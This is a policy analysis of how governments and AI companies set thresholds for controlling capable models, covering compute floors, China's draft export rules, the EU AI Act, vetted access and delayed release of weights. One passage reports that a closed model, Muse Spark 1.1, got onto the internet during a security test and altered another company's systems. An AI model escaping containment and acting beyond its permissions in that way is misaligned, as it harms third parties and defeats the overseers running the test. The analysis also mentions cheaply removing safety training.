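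The outcome could even have depended on whether and when the open model's developer disclosed its training method. Suppose the developer in the right-hand column publishes the weights but keeps its efficient training method secret. The best published methods might still need 3 × 10²⁶ operations to reach a score of 75, so the floor would rise and the closed model would become exempt from the controls. If the developer later explained the method, the closed model should stay exempt because of the promise that the floor would not fall. If the developer had explained the method on the day of release, the closed model would have stayed under control.

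The same promise could also have exempted a model that nobody else could match. Once the floor was 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company with much better methods could train a closed model with 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations and reach a score of 90. That model would fall below the floor despite being far ahead of anything available to download.

Efficient open models are the more realistic problem. ChinaTalk (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs had used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations by October 2026. If the methods behind those models count as published, matching the models takes about a fifth of 10²⁶ operations. The floor would then probably have had no effect in 2026, a year in which Chinese open-weight models came within months of the best closed models.

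### Counting the computing behind synthetic data

BIS foresaw that a developer could reduce its own computing by training on another model's output, so it required developers to count some of the other model's computing as their own. This applied if more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished data that a single model had generated. The developer then had to add to its total the operations used to generate the data and, if that model's weights were also unpublished, the operations used to train it.

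Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and uses 20 percent of them to train on unpublished answers from a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The closed model's training operations are added to the new model's, so the total is at least 2.5 × 10²⁶ and 4E091 covers the new model. If the company uses only 9 percent of the operations on those answers, the total is 5 × 10²⁵ and 4E091 does not cover the new model, though the two versions might be almost equally capable. A company could also avoid the control by publishing the generated data before training on it, but its competitors could then use the data too.

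An inspector would need records of where the training data came from and how much computing went into each part. Those records belong to the developer, and a foreign developer accused of secretly copying an American model would be unlikely to volunteer them.

### What the threshold left out

In May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department said the rule burdened industry and damaged diplomatic relations. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) dates the formal repeal to 19 November 2026, when BIS published a new rule on chip exports and on foreign data centres that sell computing to Chinese companies.

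Gupta and Reddie think the rule was vulnerable because the government never defined the harm it was trying to prevent. If officials can't say which dangerous uses a threshold blocks, its opponents don't have to show that those uses are unlikely, and the argument moves to costs and competitiveness. Gupta and Reddie propose replacing computing thresholds with benchmarks that test directly for dangerous capabilities and that evaluators keep up to date.

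They also argue that computing power is a poor guide to military usefulness. The Ukrainian military uses models with only millions of parameters on small, widely sold processors. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is meant to train a model to recognise radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Training either kind of model takes far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the same is true of many biological design tools. By the BIS formula, a tool with 650 million parameters trained on a trillion tokens would take 3.9 × 10²¹ operations, about 1/26,000 of the threshold.

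This objection is strong against a rule meant to cover AI weapons in general, but weaker against 4E091, which BIS intended for the most advanced models and not for specialised ones. Evaluators can't test a model's capabilities before it exists, whereas under a compute threshold a developer can work out from its computing budget whether it will need a licence and plan its data centres accordingly.

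### China's three thresholds

The draft controls that China's commerce and science ministries published on 16 October 2026 also use 10²⁶ operations, but as one of three thresholds for large models. The others are two trillion parameters and a "global leading" level of capability. A model has to meet only one of the three, according to ChinaTalk and *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. For a model that meets any threshold, the licence requirement would cover the weights, important intermediate versions, the source code, the architecture, and techniques for training the model or making it run faster.

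The computing threshold would not currently cover any models, since according to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10²⁶ operations. The number first appeared in a 2023 American executive order, and California also uses it. China's commerce ministry said it had consulted international practice. BIS had chosen 10²⁶ partly because foreign suppliers already offered models below it, and China is one of the main countries those suppliers come from.

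The parameter threshold matters more because Chinese developers often build mixture-of-experts models, which take far fewer operations to train than their size suggests. By the BIS formula, a model that used 2.8 trillion parameters for every token would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 6 trillion tokens. Kimi K3 has that many parameters but uses only 104 billion per token, so it would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach the same total. ChinaTalk reports that Epoch AI's data show four Chinese models above two trillion parameters since mid-2024, including Kimi K3.

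Size is also easy to adjust. A developer could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters and train for longer, losing little performance. Parameter count also doesn't show whether foreigners could get an equally good model elsewhere.

### A place in the top ten

The draft defines "global leading" as ranking among the world's top ten models in public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations or large industrial platforms. The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised ability, usage, safety, training efficiency or something else. The draft names no ranking body, and leaderboards often disagree. ChinaTalk points out that a top-ten place on any single measure, however narrow, might be enough to qualify. Read literally, the draft could require an export licence for a mediocre model because it ranked in the top ten for safety or usage.

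A ranking improves on a fixed number because it moves with the frontier without any action by officials, but it doesn't measure availability. Suppose the world's tenth-best model is Chinese and closed and scores 80, while the eleventh is an American open-weight model that scores 79.5. The control would keep almost nothing from foreign buyers, who could download the American model instead. Now suppose that no open-weight model comes close to the Chinese one, but a new closed American model overtakes it. The Chinese model drops to eleventh and becomes free to export, although foreign buyers may have no other way to obtain weights that good.

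Developers could also influence their rank. A company that wanted to avoid a licence could keep its model off the main leaderboards or enter a weaker version, while one that wanted publicity would enter its strongest version and accept the licensing paperwork.

The draft also has AI entries based on data or use. One would require a licence for a model trained on what Chinese law calls "important data", but it exempts data that anyone can lawfully obtain in public. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that a model exempt on this ground is still subject to the three thresholds. The draft would also ban outright any tools that use AI to write malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

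### Published weights and Kimi K3

China's draft exempts technology that is already public. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) lists open-source release and academic papers among the ways an AI technology can enter the public domain. The exemption covers past releases, but the first publication of a powerful new model could count as an export. Under the US control 4E091, by contrast, a developer could avoid the control by publishing the model.

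China's government has promised to make such publication easy. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), an opinion article in state media, says open-source releases will get automatic licences, with "immediate approval upon filing". Shivam reports that Alex Colville, an analyst of Chinese AI, told the South China Morning Post it was unclear what this would mean in practice. If officials never refuse a licence, the requirement amounts to registration, but it could become a real control if they began to ask questions before approving.

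Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold, so it doesn't matter that Moonshot AI probably used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But Moonshot published the weights in July, before the draft appeared.

| What Moonshot might do | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Leave Kimi K3's published weights online | Outside the controls |
| Let foreign customers use it through an API or website | Outside the controls |
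| Publish the weights of a new model of the same size | Licence needed, which should be automatic |
| Run such a model in its own cloud abroad | Licence needed, which should be automatic |
| Sell a foreign company Kimi K3's unpublished training techniques | Ordinary licence needed |

As these analyses describe it, the draft has no equivalent of the American floor. If another Chinese company had a closed model with 2.1 trillion parameters that was worse than Kimi K3 at everything, it would still need a licence to sell the weights abroad, even though the buyer could download Kimi K3 for free. The licence requirement therefore depends on whether a particular model is already public, but not on whether an adequate substitute is.

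### Registration while the draft is pending

The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters of any of the 40 listed technologies have had to register with the commerce ministry before each export, including exports already under way. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, licensing a model's weights for use abroad requires registration. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a system, and suggests that the government wants better data before deciding what to license.

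These records could help measure availability because they would show which technologies leave China and who receives them. They would be much less informative about downloads, since a developer that posts weights publicly has no list of recipients.

The consultation closed on 15 November. On 20 November Akin described the list of controlled technologies and the scope of registration as unsettled, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still called the measures a proposal. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November, before the consultation closed, so any duty it had then was to register, not to obtain a licence under the new catalogue.

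The draft may have changed what is available even without becoming law. ChinaTalk notes that the draft's exemption for published technology gives developers a reason to release large models before the final version. Ding and Anderson, however, describe recent moves by Chinese companies to filter or withhold their models, which reduce availability. Those companies also had other reasons for caution, so the draft's effect is hard to isolate.

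### Whether an American review should cover open models

An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary testing framework for advanced models in the United States. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that little is known about the resulting review programme, but that it apparently excludes both Chinese and American open-weight models. He doubts that the programme is really voluntary for closed models, because a company that refuses to take part might face export controls.

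The exemption followed a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association in response to talk of restricting Chinese open models. They argued that open models increase competition and let small companies adapt AI to their needs. Opponents of regulating open models also say that testing their safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, and that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans.

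MacCarthy agrees that banning open models in general would be a mistake, but sees no reason to exempt them from review. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. He argues that it would be odd if publishing the weights meant that version 1.2 needed less testing than version 1.1.

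He is less convincing on safeguards. He replies that people can also strip them from closed models by fine-tuning or distillation. But a closed model's provider can watch for both and close the account, while nobody can stop a person from altering a downloaded copy. He also argues that a ban on a dangerous model could cover Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. That would reduce casual use, but it wouldn't affect copies people had already made.

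The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Removable safeguards and surviving copies are reasons to doubt that officials can restrict an open model after release, but they don't count against testing it beforehand, when the developer can still decide to keep the weights private. Tests of open models would also supply the baseline for judging closed ones. CAISI has tested several Chinese open-weight models anyway, so officials can still get that information even with an exemption from the review programme. But under an exemption, the government's first chance to test an American model such as Muse Spark 1.2 could come after publication.

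### Reach and reference models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes account of how widely people use a model. It puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American and Chinese figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level. The criteria include the number of registered end-users and the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

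Under the EU Act, the spread of a model can bring duties for its developer, because a fault in the model could affect more people, whereas under the American 4E091, the spread of a good open model would have loosened the control on its closed rivals. Publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk doesn't remove the EU duties.

The user count suits hosted services, whose providers know who their customers are. Developers of open-weight models have no comparable record. If 12,000 European companies download a model and run it themselves, the developer may know of only the 300 that pay for support. The reach of the most widely available models could therefore be the hardest to prove, though the Commission can rely on the other criteria.

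The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lets developers that sign it do less testing on a new model if it is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. The new model must not do better on relevant benchmarks or differ in ways likely to increase the risk. The developer must also know the reference model well enough to make the comparison, and must have no good reason to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

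That last condition separates the Code from a marginal-risk test. Suppose a downloadable model can already build dangerous exploits, and a European company develops another that is just as capable. Under a marginal-risk test, the second model adds little risk. Under the Code, the first model wouldn't count as a safe reference just because it was already available. The clause spares developers from repeating tests on models that resemble an acceptable one.

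### Clauses in company policies

AI companies have written availability into their safety policies. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to reduce its safeguards for a category of risk if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

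Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the risk in such a case. Anthropic promised that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was vaguer, saying that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition concerns rivals' precautions and doesn't require comparing what their models can do.

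Meta put availability into the threshold. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a model could reach the most serious level only if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. A scenario that an existing model or tool already made possible would not put a new model at that level. Companies revise these policies often, so the 2025 clauses illustrate how thresholds have been designed but may no longer be in force.

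OpenAI's requirement to stay stricter than the other developer does little to keep safeguards strong if one developer is careless. Suppose four companies have equally capable models whose safeguards block 99, 97, 95 and 80 percent of harmful requests. If the first three followed only that requirement, each could drop to 81 percent. An open-weight release could lower the standard further, because skilled users can remove all of its safeguards.

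The requirement not to increase the overall risk therefore has to be the main safeguard, and its effect depends on which actors the company considers. A laxer hosted model may offer little to a sophisticated group that can run GLM-5.3, but a lot to an opportunist who can't. A company that tested only whether the two models were equally capable could overlook the opportunist and wrongly conclude that relaxing its safeguards was harmless. The company would also make this judgment itself, despite having a commercial interest in refusing fewer requests.

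### The designs side by side

The table compares the main measures. The last column is a judgement about how easily a developer could change the result without changing what people can do with its model.

| Rule | What it measures | Data needed | Speed of updating | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4E091 and China's draft: 10²⁶ operations | Computing used in training | Developer's training records | Slow, because officials must amend the rule | Moderate: train more efficiently or use another model's output |
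| 4E091: floor | Computing needed to match the best published model | Benchmark scores and the cost of published methods | Could follow each open release, once someone does the calculation | Moderate: depends on the benchmarks and on which methods are public |
| China's draft: two trillion parameters | Size of the model | Weights or design documents | Slow, because officials must amend the rule | Easy: build a slightly smaller model |
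| China's draft: top ten | Rank in public evaluations | Leaderboards, with none specified | Immediate | Easy: avoid a leaderboard or enter a weaker version |
| US voluntary review | No published threshold | Unclear | Unclear | Easy if open models are exempt: publish the weights |
| EU AI Act: reach | Registered business users | Provider's customer records | As customers register | Easy for open models, whose users need not register |
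| EU Code of Practice: reference model | Risk compared with an acceptable model | Benchmarks and detailed knowledge of both models | With each new reference model | Moderate: choose a favourable reference |
| Company clauses | Risk that other developers' models already pose | Matched tests and an estimate for each kind of actor | As fast as the company decides | Easy: the company judges its own case |

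## Setting a threshold, choosing the control and revising both

A regulator who has measured availability doesn't need to rely on training compute or leaderboard rank, except as a quick way to pick models for testing. The measurements can feed a decision procedure directly:

1. Name the harm and estimate the lowest level of capability at which it becomes serious.
2. Find the highest level that the actors of concern can already reach by any route.
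3. If they can already reach the dangerous level, leave the model alone and put the effort into defence.
4. If they can't, estimate how many months a control would delay them.
5. Weigh that delay against what lawful users would lose.
6. Choose the lightest control that achieves the delay, and decide in advance when to test again.

### Placing the threshold

As in the supercomputer method, the threshold should fall between the capability level already within reach (the lower bound) and the dangerous level (the upper bound).

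Scores on ExploitBench, the test of building browser exploits, show how quickly that range can shrink. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 32.2 percent for Kimi K3, 54.4 for GLM-5.3 and 78.0 for Anthropic's closed Mythos 5. Suppose an expert panel decided that serious harm begins at 65. In early August 2026, when Kimi K3 was the only one of these models that anyone could download, a regulator could have set the threshold anywhere from about 32 to 65. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights later that month, the range ran from about 54 to 65. A threshold of 50 would have become useless within weeks, because it would have restricted closed models weaker than a downloadable one. The GLM-5.3 score comes from Z.ai's own tests, so a regulator should confirm it before moving a legal limit.

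The upper bound of 65 is invented, and a real one would be much harder to establish than the lower bound. Experts might put it anywhere from 50 to 80, in which case GLM-5.3 has already passed the lowest estimate. The regulator then has to choose an estimate, and a cautious one makes more sense for published weights than for a hosted service.

Both bounds should refer to performance, because the model size needed for a given performance keeps falling. The *Recommendations* chapter of NTIA's 2024 report gives an example. A 2023 executive order defined models of concern partly as having tens of billions of parameters. Meta's later Llama 3 8B was too small to meet that definition, but it beat Llama 2 70B, which did meet it, on a number of benchmarks.

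### How much delay a control can still gain

For people who can get a substitute only by downloading one, the regulator can estimate the delay by subtraction:

remaining delay = expected lag − months since the closed model's release − months needed to put the rule in force

Suppose a company opens hosted access to a model in April, and officials decide in June to restrict it with a rule that takes effect in July. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for recent open-weight models in cybersecurity, so an open-weight model would match this one between August and November. The rule would therefore be in force for one to four months before the match.

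Because of AISI's warning that this range may not hold after a sudden jump in capability, officials should try shorter and longer lags too.

| Lag in months | Open-weight match | Delay if the rule starts in July | Delay if it starts in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | June | None | None |
| 4 | August | 1 month | None |
| 7 | November | 4 months | 2 months |
| 12 | April of the next year | 9 months | 7 months |

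They can also attach a probability to each lag. With a 20 percent chance of two months, 50 percent of five months and 30 percent of twelve, a rule that starts in July gains an average of 3.7 months (0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 9). Nearly three-quarters of that average comes from the twelve-month lag, so the case for the rule depends mostly on an outcome that probably won't happen. If no open model has caught up by July, the two-month lag is ruled out. The other two probabilities then rise to 62.5 and 37.5 percent, and the average gain rises to 4.6 months.

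The example resembles the history of Mythos Preview, which reached its first customers in April 2026. Four to five months later, GLM-5.3 roughly matched it at completing exploits on one public benchmark, so a rule that began in July would have gained only one or two months for that capability. It would have gained more time for cyber capability as a whole, where open models had not clearly caught up.

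The time a rule takes to come into force can matter as much as the lag. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June took Fable 5 offline within hours, but the January 2025 rule on model weights gave companies about four months to comply. By AISI's shorter estimate, four months would use up the entire lag. A government that wants both speed and public consultation has to consult and agree on the test and the response before the dangerous model appears.

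### What each mistake costs

If officials wrongly conclude that a capability is already available, they let it spread sooner and defenders lose time to prepare. The opposite error burdens lawful users with a control that protects nobody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* describes Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the directive covered the company's own foreign employees as well as its customers. If Anthropic was right that other public models could do what alarmed the government, nearly all of the resulting disruption was unnecessary.

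Restricting open weights has other drawbacks. In *Policy Approaches*, NTIA expects restrictions to slow outside research into safety, bias and how models work, and warns that investment and skilled people could move to countries with looser rules. Narrowly targeted restrictions may do less harm, it says. Defenders can also lose the use of models, which is harder to see in trade figures. Hugging Face's staff experienced this when hosted models refused to help them analyse an intrusion.

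A rough calculation shows how sure officials need to be. Let *p* be the probability that attackers already have an adequate substitute, *H* the harm per month that the control prevents if they don't, and *B* its monthly burden on everyone else. The control is worth having if

(1 − *p*) × *H* > *B*

With *H* at $50 million and *B* at $10 million, officials should impose the control unless they are more than 80 percent sure that a substitute exists. If the control also shuts out defenders and *B* rises to $30 million, they should drop it once they are 40 percent sure. Exempting defenders reduces *B*, which makes the control easier to justify.

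The calculation treats both mistakes as lasting a month at a time, which suits hosted access because decisions about it can be reversed, as the government did with the Fable 5 order after 18 days. Nobody can reverse the publication of weights, so a regulator should want stronger proof of availability before a developer publishes them than before it opens a hosted service. NTIA instead puts the burden of proof on restricting weights, which it says should require significant evidence of risk. When the evidence is thin, a short delay for testing is a reasonable compromise because it does little harm and leaves both publication and restriction possible.

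### Matching the control to the result

The table pairs typical results with the lightest control that could still help.

| Result of the assessment | Control |
|---|---|
| The actors of concern already have an adequate substitute | None on the model, but help for defenders |
| No serious harm yet, but capability is rising | Monitoring and regular tests |
| No substitute, and the model is hosted | Vetted access to the dangerous functions, with defenders first |
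| A developer is about to publish weights that would be the first adequate substitute | Early access for defenders, then a delayed release |
| No substitute, very serious harm and a long expected delay | A licence for any transfer or publication of the weights |

Monitoring restricts nobody, but NTIA notes that it takes a large investment by government, imposes costs on companies and can expose their confidential information. Officials sometimes consider other light measures that have little to do with misuse. According to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials have discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. That might discourage dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it wouldn't affect a criminal who downloads the same model.

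Vetted access works as long as the provider keeps the weights. Its main weakness is how officials or providers decide who gets access. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners. Gold reports that OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default, and The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports criticism of how officials decide which organisations to trust. Published criteria and a deadline for each application would address part of that criticism. They would also help small defenders, such as hospitals and town water companies, which are unlikely to have contacts in Washington.

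Licensing is the heaviest of these controls, and NTIA's options for it include export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and official approval before release. The government could also order hosting platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

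### Z.ai's two-week hold

While Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions and an API among the ways to use the model at launch, so ordinary customers could apparently use it during the hold, which kept the burden small.

Z.ai also used the launch to promote defence. According to Axios, the company said GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Ding and Anderson confirm that Z.ai alerted organisations to flaws before publishing the weights in August.

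Two weeks is still a short time to repair software. Suppose a model has found 1,000 serious flaws and software makers fix 5 percent of the remaining ones each day. After 14 days, 488 flaws would still be open (1,000 × 0.95¹⁴). Extending the hold to 30 days would give software makers time to fix another 273, and extending it to 60 days would let them fix 169 more, leaving 46. Users would then have to install the fixes. A developer that tracked real repairs this way could use the results to decide how long a hold should last.

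Z.ai instead set the length of its hold when it announced it, before the tests were finished. Outsiders can't tell whether a bad result would have stopped the release. If it wouldn't have, the hold only gave advance notice. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept requiring registration for access to their most capable cyber models, with no end date.

A law could make delayed release routine. The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting American AI companies from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Defenders would benefit from knowing the dates. But a schedule would also put pressure on evaluators to finish on time, so the law would have to bar publication of any model that fails.

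### Using the delay to prepare

A few months' delay does little good unless defenders use the time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner argues that preparation should be the main purpose of policy. She was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards.

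Toner's argument depends on the difference between regulating the frontier and preventing misuse. A policy aimed at the frontier covers whichever models are best at the time, and these need huge computing clusters that governments can find. A policy against misuse has to restrict a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, and the cost of reproducing that capability falls quickly after it first appears. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls real nuclear controls at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, though they still took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

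Toner instead proposes treating the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee the capability, which may be before any model has it. Governments could use the time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build defensive software with the best available models and plan for recovery from large attacks. For biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broader vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these ideas as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field. She also supports limited delays in release to lengthen the buffer.

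In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues similarly argue that controlling how AI spreads gets harder as more developers can build it, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. They want governments to also reduce the harm a capability would do at a given level of spread.

Defenders may not have enough time. Toner concedes that progress may be too fast, or the necessary changes too hard, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's figures and its warning that defenders now have less time to prepare for new types of attack. Four months may be enough to patch widely used programs, but not to replace the control systems of a country's water supply. Slow projects therefore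 have to start based on a forecast, and defenders should use the extra months a control gives them for work they can finish in time.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue for stricter limits on publishing weights, because developers can't control how a model is used once its weights are public. They also doubt that tests before release prove much, because people alter the model afterwards. They cite work in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200.

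Toh and Jain would sort AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could download small models meant for learning. More capable models for research and development would require registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Nobody could download frontier models. An independent body would define the tiers by capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. Each system would go in the highest tier that any of these criteria indicates.

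The case for such a limit is probably strongest in biology, where one successful attack could kill many people and vaccines take a long time to make. The Straits Times article *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that capable open-weight models could help people turn public information into biological weapons. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, has urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions". Both have commercial reasons for their positions, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and open ones increase demand for Nvidia's chips.

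A limit also constrains only the developers who obey it. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic flagged its Opus 4 model in 2025 as a potentially high risk for helping people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated open-weight R1 then beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous. Still, the case shows that one company's restraint does not determine what people can download.

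The two positions overlap more than their language suggests, since both would allow a temporary limit on publishing dangerous weights. They differ over what happens when another developer is about to publish equivalent weights. At that point, keeping the limit no longer delays attackers, and only Toner's measures still reduce the harm.

### NTIA's monitoring cycle

In 2024, NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence to restrict open weights, and also too little to rule out restrictions later. It proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds and act when a risk crosses one. For each risk, officials would choose early indicators, a threshold for each and a set of possible responses. NTIA treats the abilities of the best closed models as one early indicator, since open models tend to acquire them later, after a lag it calls the "policymaking runway".

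An agency worried about automated break-ins could track how often models complete AISI's 32-step network attack. It would warn network operators and start testing open-weight models before release once a closed model finished half of its runs. If an unreleased open-weight model finished three runs in ten, the agency would ask the developer to hold the weights while software makers fixed the flaws the model exploited. By July 2026, the two most reliable closed models had finished six and seven runs out of ten, so the warning would have been due. Kimi K3 had finished one, which would not have triggered a request to hold the weights.

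Even after a threshold was crossed, NTIA would restrict access only if the added risk substantially outweighed the added benefit. It also asked officials to check whether they could deal with the problem elsewhere, for instance by controlling the materials needed to make a weapon or improving filters for fraudulent email. It admitted that the government lacked the staff and skills to run such a system.

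Since then, the government has made the most progress on collecting evidence, through CAISI's tests of open-weight models. It is much harder to find any comparison of that evidence with thresholds. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that in August the White House had no plans to publish the framework for its voluntary review of advanced models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October and that there was no clear account of which models it covered.

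Even with the newer measures, a developer has no public way to find out which test result would lead to a control. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the one-page agreement of 29 September, in which six companies voluntarily promised internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. A federal task force, which the president announced on 4 October, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. The task force could usefully publish a first set of thresholds.

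### When to test again and when to stop

The Commerce Department kept the right to bring back licensing for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to The AZB. "Circumstances" could mean almost anything. A useful trigger names an event that both sides can recognise:

- an open-weight model passes the matched test
- someone compresses a capable model enough to run on much cheaper hardware
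- new tools or training methods improve models that people have already downloaded
- a closed model makes a large jump, which could give a new control more time to work
- investigators find a bypass, or the provider fixes one

A control should also have an expiry date, because officials may not notice a trigger and rarely have much incentive to end their own rules. They can set the date using the estimate of how much longer the control will delay attackers. If a rule that starts in July is expected to delay them by one to four months, officials can test again in August and let the rule lapse in November unless a new test shows that attackers still have no substitute.

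Yearly reviews, the minimum suggested for supercomputers, would be too slow for AI. If officials test at fixed intervals and a substitute could appear at any time, an obsolete control stays in place for half the interval on average, or six months with annual tests and six weeks with quarterly ones. Since the whole delay may be only four months, it makes sense to test every major open-weight release as it appears.

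Automatic expiry is safer for hosted access than for weights. If a limit on a hosted service lapses by mistake, officials can reimpose it the next day, but a developer may publish weights within an hour of a lapse. For weights, the law could instead require a decision by a fixed date and, if the test is late, keep the limit for a short, defined period.

The people who run the new test should have no stake in the result. A company subject to the control wants the evaluator to find substitutes, and the officials who imposed it may want to show that they were right. Even CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also issues the export licences. The result would be easier to trust, whichever way it went, if a second laboratory also ran the test, using private tasks and a margin agreed before testing.

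### When each release raises the baseline

Judging each model against what is already available can let risk build up. Suppose a regulator approves any release that raises attackers' success rate by no more than 10% over existing models. Ten successive releases that each just meet the limit would multiply the success rate by 2.6 (1.1¹⁰), though no single approval would look reckless. Developers already make such comparisons. Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by arguing that its safeguards reduced the risk to about the level of models already in use. That comparison is relevant to whether the government's order could reduce the risk, but it doesn't establish that the existing level is acceptable.

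One remedy is to compare every model with what was available on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026. The tenth release would then show an increase of 160 percent instead of 10 percent. But this increase includes harm that people could already do with the ninth model, so it overstates how much harm stopping the tenth would prevent.

Another option is to cap the total increase. A cap of 50 percent since the fixed date would allow four releases that each add 10 percent (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46), but not a fifth. A cap makes the build-up visible, but developers who publish early use up the allowance, even if a later model would do more good. Foreign releases also use it up, and the regulator can't refuse them.

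An absolute limit can be applied without calculating how widely a capability is available. Toh and Jain add a "Capability Boundary", above which nobody should build or deploy a system, however carefully they restrict access. Such a limit can't drift upwards with each release. It can still fail if one developer ignores it, because attackers could then get the capability even if other companies stay below the limit.

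The objection is right about the total risk, but an ineffective control doesn't become effective because that total is high. A regulator can use the two measurements for different decisions. Measuring against the current baseline shows whether stopping the next release would delay anyone, while measuring against the fixed date shows how much danger has accumulated and how much to spend on defence.

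The current baseline can also be misleading when several developers are about to release similar models at the same time. If three American companies plan to publish equally dangerous models in the same month, each can truthfully argue that its own release adds nothing, because the other two will publish anyway. A regulator with authority over all three should assess the releases together, since one decision could stop them all.

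### Publishing weights to end a control

If publication ends a control, some developers will publish for that reason. A company whose closed model needs a licence could pay another firm to release an open-weight equivalent. If licensing costs the company $40 million a year in lost sales and the open release costs $10 million, the payment is a good investment. According to ChinaTalk, China's draft rules create a similar incentive to publish early.

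A regulator has to count the new model as available, because attackers can use it whatever the publisher's motive was, and the old control has lost its purpose. To prevent this, the regulator has to act before publication, with a rule that covers the first release and takes effect the day the rule is announced. China's immediate registration requirement did part of this, but it apparently delayed releases very little. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) relays a report from an account affiliated with state media that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement.

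The regulator should also check that the published model is a real substitute. A developer could train a model to do well on the benchmark that decides the control, even though it fails at the actual task. Testing the model on new, private tasks would expose this. A company that would benefit from a rival remaining subject to the control could instead postpone its own open release, which would be harder to detect.

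### How Chinese restrictions could change the lag

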